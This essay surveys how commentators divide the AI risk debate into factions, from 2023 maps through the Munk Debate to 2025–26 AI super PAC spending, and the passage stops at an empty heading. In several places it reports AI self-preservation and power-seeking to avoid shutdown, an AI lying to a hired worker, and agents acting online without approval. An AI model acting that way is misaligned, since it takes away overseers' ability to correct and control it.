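# How journalists and commentators sort the AI risk debate into three or four camps

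## What a faction map is and why they appeared in 2023

In August 2023, Long listed the American investor Reid Hoffman among the "boosters" of artificial intelligence (AI) in *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* (2023). In September, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier quoted him under the heading "warriors" in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), on Schneier on Security. Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and invested early in OpenAI, sorts people into four camps of his own and, Knowledge at Wharton reported, counts himself among the cautiously optimistic "bloomers".

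All of these writers were drawing faction maps. A faction map is an article, list or chart that sorts participants in the AI debate into a few named groups, or poles. Newspapers, broadcasters, bloggers, university centers and political organizers have published such maps since the spring of 2023, often for newcomers. Long wanted something he could explain to "smart friends and family members". Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* adapted a talk for journalists who were about to start covering AI.

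Most faction maps are lists. The Washington Post's guide, which ITPro Today republished as *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), has four entries, each giving a camp's argument, the people and money behind it, and a judgment of its influence.

Other mapmakers draw a chart with one question on each axis, which gives four quadrants. A reader of Long's essay posted one in the comments. One axis showed how fast AI is moving toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can), and the other showed how risky AI is. Boosters think progress is fast and AI is not very risky. Doomers think progress is fast and AI is very risky. People who worry mainly about job loss or disinformation think progress is slow but AI is risky. Long's list had no name for the fourth quadrant, slow and not very risky. Long asked who might belong there, and someone suggested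 "sceptics", adding that such people find AI less important and so take less part in the argument.

### The poles that keep coming back

The names vary from map to map, but most maps contain some version of the doomer, the ethicist, the accelerationist and the skeptic.

Doomers think advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe unless governments or companies stop it or slow it down. They worry most about existential risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They argue that building something smarter than its builders is dangerous in itself, and that no one has a reliable method for making such a system do what its programmers intend. A system with a goal might seek power, and harm people, to avoid being turned off. Many in this camp state a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. The computer scientist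 Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risk, put his at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2026).

The safety camp holds a wide range of views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, wants development shut down worldwide. Others want more research, regulation, or a slower pace. The Post's guide has separate entries for "AI safety" and "AI doomers", though it notes that both groups frequent the same online forums. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, uses the term "safetyists" and reports that rival factions use "AI doomers" derisively, often for effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. It first focused on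 global poverty and later became a large funder of work on AI risk, partly because its thinkers reasoned that extinction would also prevent future generations from existing.

Ethicists focus on the harm AI already does to people. Researchers reported racial bias in facial recognition and prison sentencing tools in 2016, and ethicists also point to hiring software that rates women's résumés lower, mass surveillance, and contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. They argue that people at particular companies choose to build and sell these systems and should answer for the results. Many say that talk of an apocalypse overstates what AI can do, works as advertising for the companies and distracts from present harms. Some add that nothing about the technology is inevitable and that companies could build it without hurting vulnerable communities. The best known of these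 ethicists is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

Accelerationists want companies to build AI faster and governments to regulate it lightly. Their moral argument, as Prospect summarized it, is that AI will save lives, so people now owe it to future generations to speed up the research. They expect medical advances, higher living standards and the automation of dangerous work, and they count every delay as a loss of lives and discoveries. According to Justen, they also worry that governments could use regulation as a means of control and that large firms could use it to shut out small ones.

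Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, took shape on Twitter (now X) in late 2022 around the account BasedBeffJezos, whose then-anonymous owner claimed that the universe favors civilizations that capture and use more energy, and that building AI goes along with that tendency. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen popularized a milder version. According to Justen, fewer people identify as e/acc today than at its peak in 2024, and much of its outlook has been taken up by the tech right, the technology investors and executives allied with the Trump administration. The tech right also argues that regulation could let China overtake the United States.

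### Two kinds of skeptic

"Skeptic" is the most ambiguous of the labels because it covers two separate doubts. A capability skeptic doubts that current methods will soon produce AGI. A risk skeptic doubts that AI threatens human survival, whatever they think of its abilities. The two doubts often go together, since a system with modest abilities is unlikely to threaten human survival, but a person can hold either without the other. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, Mounk interviews a philosopher who is only a risk skeptic. Williams expects a technological revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, and in much less time. A capability skeptic might think AGI is fifty years away and still fear it.

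Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who describe AI as a "normal technology", partly share both doubts. They think AI will transform society as electricity or the internet did, and they reject the idea of an impending superintelligence and the utopias and disasters people attach to it. McQue gives their view its own entry.

Faction maps also apply the label "skeptic" to different groups. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard divides the debate into an "AI Triad" of accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics, and its panel on the three included Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. Justen places that institute in the ethics camp, so a "skeptic" in the Triad looks much like an ethicist elsewhere. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* uses "Skeptics" for religious and populist conservatives who see more danger than opportunity in rapid AI development.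 Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) uses a similar label, "doubters", for people who still think of AI as glitchy chatbots and viral failures and who do not use its full capabilities. They doubt today's products and may have no opinion about AGI.

### People, positions and institutions

Maps also differ in whether they sort people or positions. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) names four groups of people in the industry, then switches to five worries: killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security. Those are positions, and one person could hold all five. Long described three positions and attached famous names to each. When readers objected that real people did not fit, he conceded that he needed to do better at "describing positions vs describing people".

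*Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP published in The Standard, by contrast consists largely of names. It lists Hinton, Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, among the doomers, and Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, among those who want to go faster. Its "cautious middle" is mostly companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

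A third possibility is to sort institutions from the start. Justen requires a "tribe" to have shared beliefs, a sense of camaraderie and some infrastructure, such as annual events, funders or forums. He leaves out the widely read "normal technology" view because nobody hosts conferences or spends millions to build a community around it. Gage's *The AI Factions*, written for political organizers and activists, covers the money, policy positions and internal quarrels of six factions as well as their beliefs.

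*AI discourse analyzed* collected posts by about 740 influential accounts on X, used an AI system to summarize each account's views, and then grouped the summaries into five clusters without a predefined list of camps. This method sorts public statements, which may differ from what the account holders believe.

Whether a map sorts people, positions or institutions affects how to check its accuracy. If Hinton changed his mind, a map of people would need updating, but a map of positions would still be accurate. A map of institutions could be accurate even if half the staff privately disagreed with their employers.

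### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

The camps existed before anyone mapped them. Justen traces the worry about superintelligence to the Extropians, a mid-1990s mailing list where the teenage Yudkowsky was still urging people to reach the "Singularity" (a runaway leap in machine intelligence) as fast as possible. The ethics camp grew out of research on fairness and bias in the mid-2010s. Few outsiders had a reason to tell these groups apart until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

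Then three public warnings came within about ten weeks. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not. Yudkowsky responded in *Time* that a pause was not enough, and that the world should shut AI development down and governments should be ready to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind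 and Amodei, who were all building AI, as well as Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

The warnings in these documents came from people who disagreed with one another, which made the debate hard to follow. Some of the people warning of extinction ran the companies that others wanted to stop. Some of the sharpest attacks on the March letter came from critics of the industry, such as Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote that it "distracts from the real issues". Accelerationists called the whole subject a doomsday fantasy. Politicians were also unsure. When a reporter asked President Biden that spring whether AI was dangerous, he replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be."

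The first maps were Semafor's guide, published on March 31, days after the letter, and the Post's, which was out by April 12. Both open with the letter and Yudkowsky's article, which clearly prompted them. Long's essay came in August, and Sanders and Schneier's in September. By December, scholars were writing about the quarrel too. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people most concerned with AI's existing social impacts and those most concerned with the future risks of powerful systems, and treats the March letter as the event that revealed this conflict.

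Demand for faction maps rose again in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused his employers of gambling with people's lives. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had carried out unapproved activities online. AFP and NPR both published guides in September.

The table gives the maps of the debate as a whole, in order of date as far as it is known.

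| Date | Author or publisher | Poles |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Semafor | race forward; be cautious; focus on social issues; stop indefinitely |
| April 2023 | The Washington Post, republished by ITPro Today | AI safety; AGI believers; AI doomers; AI ethicists |
| August 2023 | Long | pragmatists or realists; doomers; boosters |
| September 2023 | Sanders and Schneier, on Schneier on Security | doomsayers; reformers; warriors |
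| January 2025 | Hoffman, in Knowledge at Wharton | doomers; gloomers; zoomers; bloomers |
| Undated, covers events to December 2025 | Justen | AI safety; Ethics & Bias, or "Bluesky AI"; e/acc; Tech Right; MAGA Base |
| April 2026 | Axios | power users; doubters; resisters |
| September 2026 | AFP, in The Standard | doomers; accelerationists; a cautious middle |
| September 2026 | McQue, for NPR | effective accelerationists and the tech right; populist right; safetyists; effective altruists; AI ethics; AI as a normal technology |
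| 2026, third version | Gage | six factions, among them AI Safety, AI Ethics, Tech Right, MAGA and AI Populists |
| Undated | Berkman Klein Center | accelerationists; safetyists; skeptics |
| Undated | *AI discourse analyzed* | five clusters, among them the Pragmatic Safety Establishment, the High P(doom)ers and the Frontier Capability Maximizers |

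## The case for the maps: the debate has more than two sides

The best argument for faction maps is that newcomers will probably expect the AI debate to have two sides, for and against the technology, like the debates over gun control or abortion, and this expectation misleads them. Semafor made this point about the warnings alone in March 2023, when it wrote that the message that AI is dangerous "can't be lumped into one category". People who call AI dangerous may want opposite laws, and those who dismiss the danger may contradict each other about why.

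### The Washington Post's four factions

The Washington Post's guide, which ITPro Today republished, goes through argument, backers and influence for each of its four factions.

"AI safety" once meant only practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, the Post explained. Some people now in the field hold a view called longtermism, which weighs the good an action does over millions of years. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that a safe superhuman AI could help humanity settle the stars and make trillions of future lives possible. The Post said funding had come from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped start, and from the FTX Future Fund, a major donor until the crypto firm behind it went bankrupt. It said longtermists worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and had found some useful ways to make AI safer for users.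 The Post also mentioned a much-cited 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance that humans would lose control of AI and perish. It added that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received support from four organizations with links to effective altruism.

"AGI believers" care about safety too, but they are driven by excitement about building AGI. The Post traced this camp to OpenAI, DeepMind and a handful of rich investors. The camp's influence had grown fastest. After ChatGPT, interviewers were asking the heads of Microsoft and Google about AGI, a marginal subject a few years before.

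The entry on "AI doomers" begins with Yudkowsky. His institute received $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel in its early years and about $14.8 million from Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020. Critics in the field thought his theories didn't apply to modern machine learning, but he had influenced better-known people, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Altman had tweeted that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding up AGI.

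The Post listed Gebru and her co-authors under "AI ethicists" and noted that much of the research exposing the failures of AI systems came from scholars of color, many of them Black women, and from junior researchers with little funding. The camp was losing influence in industry, where Microsoft, Twitch and Twitter were laying off their ethics teams, but gaining it in government. Gebru had spoken to the European Parliament in favor of slowing the industry down.

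The guide's most useful decision is to give doomers their own entry. Safety researchers and Yudkowsky both worried about AI, but the researchers, some of whom worked for the companies building it, were trying to make the technology work, while Yudkowsky wanted those companies to stop. A two-sided account would put them on the same side, and a politician who asked that side for advice would get two incompatible answers.

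Asking who is behind each camp is also helpful because it shows connections that the four arguments alone do not. Yudkowsky, the leading doomer, introduced Thiel to DeepMind, one of the two companies at the center of the AGI believers' entry. Open Philanthropy paid for both safety research and Yudkowsky's institute. The Post warned that the groups were "fairly fluid".

The guide has no entry for skeptics. It mentions doubts about what AI can do only in passing, in a remark that most experts deny that tools like GPT-4 understand text as people do, and in the ethicists' complaint that apocalyptic talk exaggerates the technology's abilities. Someone who thought AGI was far off and had no particular interest in bias or labor conditions would have had no place on this map. This became a practical problem two months later, when two well-known scientists who fitted none of the four entries well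 argued in public that AI would not destroy humanity.

### Long's three camps

Adam David Long, one of the listeners, thought both scientists had made strong arguments but could not reconcile them. In *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, he proposed that the trouble came from expecting two sides. He wrote that three camps were arguing, and that on almost every important issue two of them joined against the third.

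He uses "doomers" in the usual sense. His "realists" or "pragmatists" worry about what powerful people will do with AI, and his "boosters" worry that fear and overregulation will keep AI from saving the world. Three propositions show how the camps combine.

| Proposition | Realists | Doomers | Boosters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses serious risks that some people are downplaying | agree | agree | disagree |
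| Existential risk should not be a priority now | agree | disagree | agree |
| AGI may be only a few years away | disagree | agree | agree |

Realists and doomers accuse boosters of harming society by playing down the risks. Realists and boosters accuse doomers of harming it by drawing attention to extinction, and doomers and boosters accuse realists of harming it by refusing to admit how fast the technology is moving. Each camp therefore has two sets of opponents, who disagree with each other.

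*Can Humanity Survive AI*, an essay that sorts the debate into its own three camps, describes a similar overlap. In its account, boosters such as Andreessen agree with the safety camp that AGI is possible, but they expect it to bring a golden age and fear that regulators will stifle it.

The scheme helps newcomers most with the quarrel between realists and doomers. Long described a kind of discussion he had watched repeatedly, in which two experts begin by agreeing that AI poses real dangers the public does not understand. One then compares society to a ship heading for an iceberg and sees no point in discussing how the crew treats third-class passengers. The other replies that the iceberg is science fiction and that AI is already spreading propaganda and denying people loans and jobs. Soon each accuses the other of wasting everyone's time. Long thought both were arguing in good faith, and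 he suspected that the public gives up at this point because the critics of AI cannot agree on the basics.

His readers added reasons why the two camps struggle to work together despite sharing an opponent. One pointed out that much safety research aims to make AI controllable, and that a controllable AI is a better tool for the companies and governments the realists distrust. Another worried that rules against everyday harms would make AI look safe while leaving the existential danger in place. On these accounts, each camp's remedy makes the other's problem worse, which explains the hostility better than stubbornness does.

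### The Munk Debate of June 2023

The event that puzzled Long was a Munk Debate, one of a series that a Canadian charitable foundation runs in Toronto. The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for it on June 22. Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Bengio and LeCun both hold the Turing Award, computing's highest honor.

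Before the debate, 67% of the audience accepted the motion, 33% rejected it, and 92% said they might change their minds. According to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the official result was a three-point swing against the motion, so about 64% still accepted it. LeCun and Mitchell still won, because the series gives victory to the side that gains votes.

A three-point shift is weak evidence. The voting system failed at the end of the evening and the audience voted later by email, so the change could be due to who replied. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but the net figure cannot establish that, since people who moved in opposite directions offset one another. The vote also did not record people's reasons. Someone who switched to "no" might have been persuaded by LeCun or Mitchell, who made quite different arguments.

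The Hub (2023) published interviews that the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, recorded with all four speakers before they went on stage. LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem". He argued that nobody has yet invented the kind of system that could reach human-level intelligence, so asking how to make it safe is like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe. He did expect people to build such systems, deliberately and gradually, and to give up if they could not make them safe. He also denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He said humans have that wish because they evolved as a hierarchical social species, and engineers would have no reason to build it into a machine.

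Mitchell based her case on current AI systems, which she said have no desires or agency and are tools that people use. Her example was newspaper reports that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the test websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to him. She had looked into the story and found that a person had prompted the model throughout, suggested hiring a worker and typed everything in, and that the model could not access the web. She doubted that a system trained only on text could acquire the knowledge people gain from having bodies and acting in the world. She saw no evidence that AI would soon become autonomous enough to take over human decisions.

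The two cases are compatible in some respects. LeCun also thought that large language models lacked essential components, and a person could believe both that human-level AI is a long way off and that engineers will make it safe when it comes. They conflict in others. LeCun called today's language models "intrinsically unsafe" and was calm about it only because he expected researchers to replace them within five years, while Mitchell saw nothing to fear from the models themselves. LeCun described AI as the solution to hate speech and terrorist propaganda on social media, but Mitchell expected it to magnify disinformation and bias. They also had different reasons for being calm about malicious users. LeCun counted on well-funded good people having the stronger AI, and Mitchell counted on the resilience of institutions.

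The difference matters after the debate because different developments would undermine each case. If someone built a new kind of system that could plan and act on its own, Mitchell's argument would lose its main support, but LeCun's would survive because he predicted such systems. If companies reached human-level AI by enlarging the current models, the result would be dangerous by LeCun's own premise. A voter who had grouped both speakers under "AI is not a threat" would not know which development to watch for.

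The other team was more united. Long called both men doomers, and neither man's reasons undercut the other's. Tegmark listed three routes to disaster: a system that relentlessly pursues the wrong goal, a murderous person with a very capable assistant, and a gradual loss of control as companies and armies that rely on AI outcompete those that do not. Bengio began with malicious or misguided users, then explained how a machine might come to protect itself, because survival helps with almost any goal.

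### Whether the scheme explains the alliances

Part of Long's pattern follows from arithmetic. When three groups answer a yes-or-no question and do not all agree, two must form a coalition against the third. This happens in any dispute divided into three camps, so the coalitions alone do not prove anything about AI.

The strongest point in Long's essay is that a different camp stands alone in each row of his table, which could not happen if the debate ran along a single line. If doomers were at one end, boosters at the other and realists in between, a yes-or-no question would split the line at one point. It could isolate the doomers or the boosters, but never the realists. Yet the realists are alone on AGI in Long's table. Reordering the camps does not help, because every camp is alone once and one of them has to be in the middle. If Long's table is right, at least two separate questions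 divide the participants, and people who picture a scale from optimism to pessimism will keep misreading them.

The table is less reliable as a list of the camps that exist. Three yes-or-no propositions allow eight combinations. Two make little sense, because a person who wants existential risk treated as a priority can hardly deny that AI poses serious risks. Long named three of the remaining six. Another covers people who expect AGI soon and fear mass unemployment or dictatorship more than extinction. A fifth covers people who think AGI is distant but want work on existential risk to start now. Bengio came close to this view in his interview, saying he would worry even if superhuman AI were twenty years away, given how little the world had done about climate change in several decades. The last is the unnamed quadrant of people who find AI neither imminent nor very risky. One of Long's readers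 put the economist Robin Hanson there, since Hanson expects AI to matter enormously in the end but not soon.

A remark in Semafor helps explain why some combinations of views are more common than others. One of the article's two writers argued that if you believe AGI is about to arrive and take over, "all other concerns really become secondary". A belief about timing can therefore shape a person's priorities, but it isn't enough to determine them, since boosters in Long's scheme also expect AGI soon and don't fear it. Their priorities must also depend on whether they believe people can control such a system.

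Long also made guesses about debates that had not taken place. He expected doomers and realists to unite against boosters on whether too much regulation is a bigger threat than too little. Interviews with the Munk speakers allow a rough check, and they fit his guess. Tegmark wanted something like the American drug regulator for AI, and Mitchell was optimistic about governments' efforts to write rules, while LeCun trusted engineers and thought nobody had an incentive to build dangerous machines unless they meant harm.

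Long's guess about AGI fits LeCun poorly. Long expected boosters and doomers to agree that something like AGI was likely within five years, and he had named LeCun as a booster. But LeCun told The Hub that AI systems would not take over the world "anytime soon" and that the field had not invented what human-level AI requires. A reader of Long's essay raised the same objection. LeCun's opponents did not agree on his view. Bengio listed him among experts who thought human-level AI could come in a few years, while Tegmark said only that LeCun had shortened his estimate and should speak for himself. *Can Humanity Survive AI* makes the weaker claim that boosters think AGI is possible. That would fit LeCun, but it would not separate boosters from realists such as Mitchell, who declined to say what AI might be like in 500 years.

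Long's third guess shows that the three camps can help explain alliances but not predict them. He expected realists to welcome the European Union's AI Act as a start, boosters to oppose it for stifling innovation, and doomers to oppose it for missing the main risk. Doomers would then side with realists on regulation in general but with boosters on an actual law. Both guesses are plausible, but nobody could derive them from the three camps, because Long had to know what each camp thought of the matter before he could sort the answers. The scheme does explain how alliances can shift while everyone's principles stay the same.

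The definition of "realist" adds to this difficulty because it is loose enough to fit almost anybody. Long put Gebru in the camp for fearing large technology companies, and the national security writer Klon Kitchen for fearing China. The two would presumably disagree about whether the US government should help American AI companies grow faster to stay ahead of China. One reader called the grouping "catastrophic", arguing that people working on AI safety need to understand competition with China and that the grouping made it a rival camp's issue. Justen mentions that Steve Bannon, the populist strategist, and Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator, ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Long's scheme could explain that, since both object to powerful people of some kind, but it could also have explained their taking opposite sides.

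A comment under the essay suggests a deeper reason for there being three camps. The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how societies govern new technology, describes a "trilemma" in which participation, safety and progress are hard to secure together. If realists guard participation, doomers safety and boosters progress, then two camps will unite whenever the third asks them to make sacrifices for the good it cares about most. That would explain the rotation in the table, but it is only a suggestion, and Mitchell doesn't fit it neatly. She told The Hub that talk of extinction could "wipe out some of its potential benefits for humanity", which is the booster's complaint. She had also argued against a similar motion in a 2021 podcast, before ChatGPT, with Stuart Russell on the other side. Her case, as Munk Debates' *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* (2021)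 summarized it, combined the realist's argument that AI was nowhere near human understanding with the booster's argument that unfounded fear was delaying discoveries that could unlock "untold creativity and progress".

### The trouble with "realist"

One of Long's readers objected that "realist" and "pragmatist" are loaded terms, since nobody wants to argue against realism. The reader proposed the admittedly made-up word "mundane-ist" for people who think AI's dangers are basically those of any new technology.

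Long replied that he was still looking for the right term and had settled on these as the least bad. He wanted something short that conveyed a priority on present or near-term harms and was unlikely to offend the people it described. He had also tried and failed to build an acronym, SAFEr, from "skeptical, accountable, fair, ethical". He wrote that he aimed to present the position at its strongest without judging the debate as a whole.

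The reply answers only half of the objection. Long took care not to offend the realists, but he kept the derisive "doomer". His essay also describes doomers as "extreme pessimists" and boosters as "extreme optimists". A reader who meets two extremes and a group of realists will put the realists in the sensible middle of a single line, the arrangement his table rules out.

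## The case for sorting by money and power

Long sorted people by what they believed and assumed they meant what they said. A month later the New York Times published an essay by data scientist Nathan Sanders and security technologist Bruce Schneier, who asked what each camp stood to gain. They wrote that the argument over AI is also "a contest about control and power", over who gets resources and who is accountable for the results. The full text is on Schneier on Security.

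Sanders and Schneier worried that lawmakers who take every argument at face value may pass rules that mainly help the people who proposed them. The heads of some leading AI companies, for example, were asking for regulation that they said would protect the public from criminals and terrorists. Sanders and Schneier pointed out that such regulation would be expensive to obey, so it would probably also protect those companies from start-ups. A map of the debate that included only the companies' argument would give readers no reason to ask who could afford to comply.

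### Four vocabularies, three factions

Sanders and Schneier began by noting that the camps tend to describe the dangers of AI in different words. Some speakers talk about safety, some about ethics or integrity, some about security and some about economics. A listener can use these words to guess the speaker's faction and then ask whose interests that way of talking serves.

People who talk about safety are the "doomsayers" (the doomers of other maps), and people who talk about ethics or integrity are the "reformers" (the ethicists). People who talk about either security or economics are the "warriors", who want the United States to win a technological race. The paper doesn't explain why it merges these last two vocabularies. The likely reason is a belief that both serve the same people, namely American tech tycoons and the agencies and defense contractors they work with.

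The merger shows a limit of the method. Sanders and Schneier concede that some warriors have genuine fears about national security, while others simply want money. Both kinds use the same words, so vocabulary can reveal a speaker's faction but not whether the speaker is sincere. To judge sincerity, Sanders and Schneier needed facts about investments, and they noted that tech moguls such as Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, warn policymakers about China while investing in national security businesses.

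### Whom the essay accuses and whom it supports

Sanders and Schneier put Hinton and Bengio among the doomsayers, along with wealthy longtermists such as Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded prominent AI safety research centers. They suggested that the scientists, having built such impressive systems, are deeply invested in the idea that those systems have no limits. They borrowed the historian David Brock's term "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the real suffering of the present. They said little about whether the doomsayers' claim is true. They answered it mainly by citing the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks people will see the dangers coming and have time to change course.

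The authors side with the reformers, among whom they name Gebru, Safiya Umoja Noble, Cathy O'Neil and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. They say that people in this group are often motivated by knowing what it is like to be harmed by an algorithm. They also say that many of its leaders are women, people of color or L.G.B.T.Q., though they admit that "we don't have a census" and give no figures for the size of any faction.

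They did not apply their own question to the reformers. The headline describes all three factions as craving power, but the article never specifies what power the reformers want. Researchers and nonprofit groups also compete for grants, jobs and the attention of governments. A reader who applied the method consistently would ask about those interests, even if they turned out to be small compared with a technology company's.

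The essay has no separate camp for accelerationists. It lists Altman and Zuckerberg, who were asking for rules, as warriors alongside Hoffman, who wanted to accelerate AI development. Its reasoning about money would have separated Hoffman from the other two, because an established company can gain from expensive rules, while an investor in new companies usually loses. Its labels group all three together, so its two ways of sorting people give different results.

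Because the authors saw the danger as concentrated corporate power, they wanted governments to enforce the rules already known to limit it. They quoted the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks fears of AI wiping out humanity are really fears of uncontrolled capitalism. They also wanted a "public option", meaning AI developed under public direction that would compete with private companies as a public insurance plan competes with private insurers. Companies would have to be more open while they develop a system and would be legally responsible for what it does. Most of this would make sense whether or not AI threatens human survival, though a doomer could reply that a public laboratory might build the fatal system as easily as a private one.

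### The super PACs of 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Sanders and Schneier had to infer people's interests from their careers and investments. By 2026 some of those interests were on record with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), because people in the AI industry had begun funding super PACs. These are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

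Two networks dominated the spending. Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First launched some months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Its affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a stronger law.

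The table's figures for gifts to Leading the Future are from FEC records, as given in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced its own total in July, and Sledge (2026) reported Amodei's personal gift in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The spending and results are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published just after the November election.

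| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Large known gifts | $50 million from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm; $25 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | $40 million from Anthropic to the nonprofit; $1 million from Dario Amodei |
| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

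Stan cites a tracker with a different total, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the gap may come from Leading the Future's spending on races for state office, such as Florida governor.

The sums that groups announce are harder to trace than those they disclose in filings. NOTUS (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliated super PACs and nonprofits claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. But Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the main committee had raised $75.54 million by March 31, 2026. According to an FEC filing (2026), $25 million of that came in the first three months of 2026, leaving about $50 million for 2025. The affiliates would have to account for the rest of the $125 million, and nonprofits generally do not have to name their donors.

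Anthropic gave its $40 million to Public First on condition that none of it go toward electing any candidate, though press accounts often treat the group as Anthropic's side of the fight. When Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, Anthropic had given only the first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). About three quarters of the money raised by then had come from other donors.

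The two networks backed opposite sides in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) quoted the head of a technology trade group as saying it was the only race up to then in which the two sides had opposed each other. Sledge calculated from FEC records that the networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, about two fifths of it on this race. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

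### Boomers against doomers

Reporters soon divided this contest into two sides. In December 2025, Areas Munhoz and Brody (2025) predicted a battle between "the AI boomers and the AI doomers" in *The tech battles won't slow down in 2026*, published in Punchbowl News. The boomers were Leading the Future, which planned to spend $100 million, and the doomers were two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, who hoped to raise $50 million for the super PACs that became Public First's.

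"Doomers" is a poor label for Carson's side. He told Punchbowl that most people are anxious about AI and not opposed to it, and his allies say the technology needs guardrails to flourish. When Anthropic made its first gift, it listed its priorities as openness about the most powerful models, a federal framework, limits on exports of AI chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Yudkowsky would not find those measures sufficient. In July Anthropic went further and asked that governments be able to block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, but it still expected AI to extend human life and bring a century of progress in a decade. NDTV Profit described both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI" that rely largely on tech money.

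Applying Sanders and Schneier's principle to campaign money leaves out the reformers, the faction they supported. Neither network exists to fight biased algorithms or exploited labor. The Post noted in 2023 that much of the research on such harms came from people with little funding, and a map based on donations can show only camps that have donors. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, connects the election money to rationalists, effective altruists and accelerationists. It also reports a sharper criticism from Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who regard the quarrel among those three groups as a family dispute because all of them expect superintelligence soon and disagree mainly about speed.

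The spending may also have helped to create the two poles, making the two-sided map more accurate. In *Failing the Future*, an essay from spring 2026 that urges accelerationists to moderate, Leicht argued that the contest between the networks was reducing a many-sided issue to a vote for or against. He thought a moderate politician could only side fully with the accelerationists, side fully with the populists who oppose AI, or stay out of it.

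### Whether the vocabulary still works

The election advertisements show a limit of the vocabulary method. Before the March 2026 primary in Texas, an arm of Leading the Future ran an ad for the Republican Chris Gober that did not explicitly mention AI but praised his support for investment in technology to "defeat China" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Sanders and Schneier would have recognized this as warrior language, and the sponsor was indeed an industry group. But to apply the method, a viewer would first have had to know that the ad was related to AI, and only the sponsor's name would have indicated that.

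Elsewhere, the two sides have adopted each other's vocabulary, presumably because voters like both safety and beating China. Leading the Future's directors told Axios (*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026) that they wanted a national framework that "protects the safety of users, families, and communities". Anthropic, on the other side, says its policies will keep America ahead of "authoritarian adversaries". Someone sorting by the 2023 vocabulary alone could put either network in either faction. The networks still differ on whether Congress should override state laws, and their ads are sometimes clear about this. An early ad against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to the public radio station WYSU (2026).

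### What a motive can show

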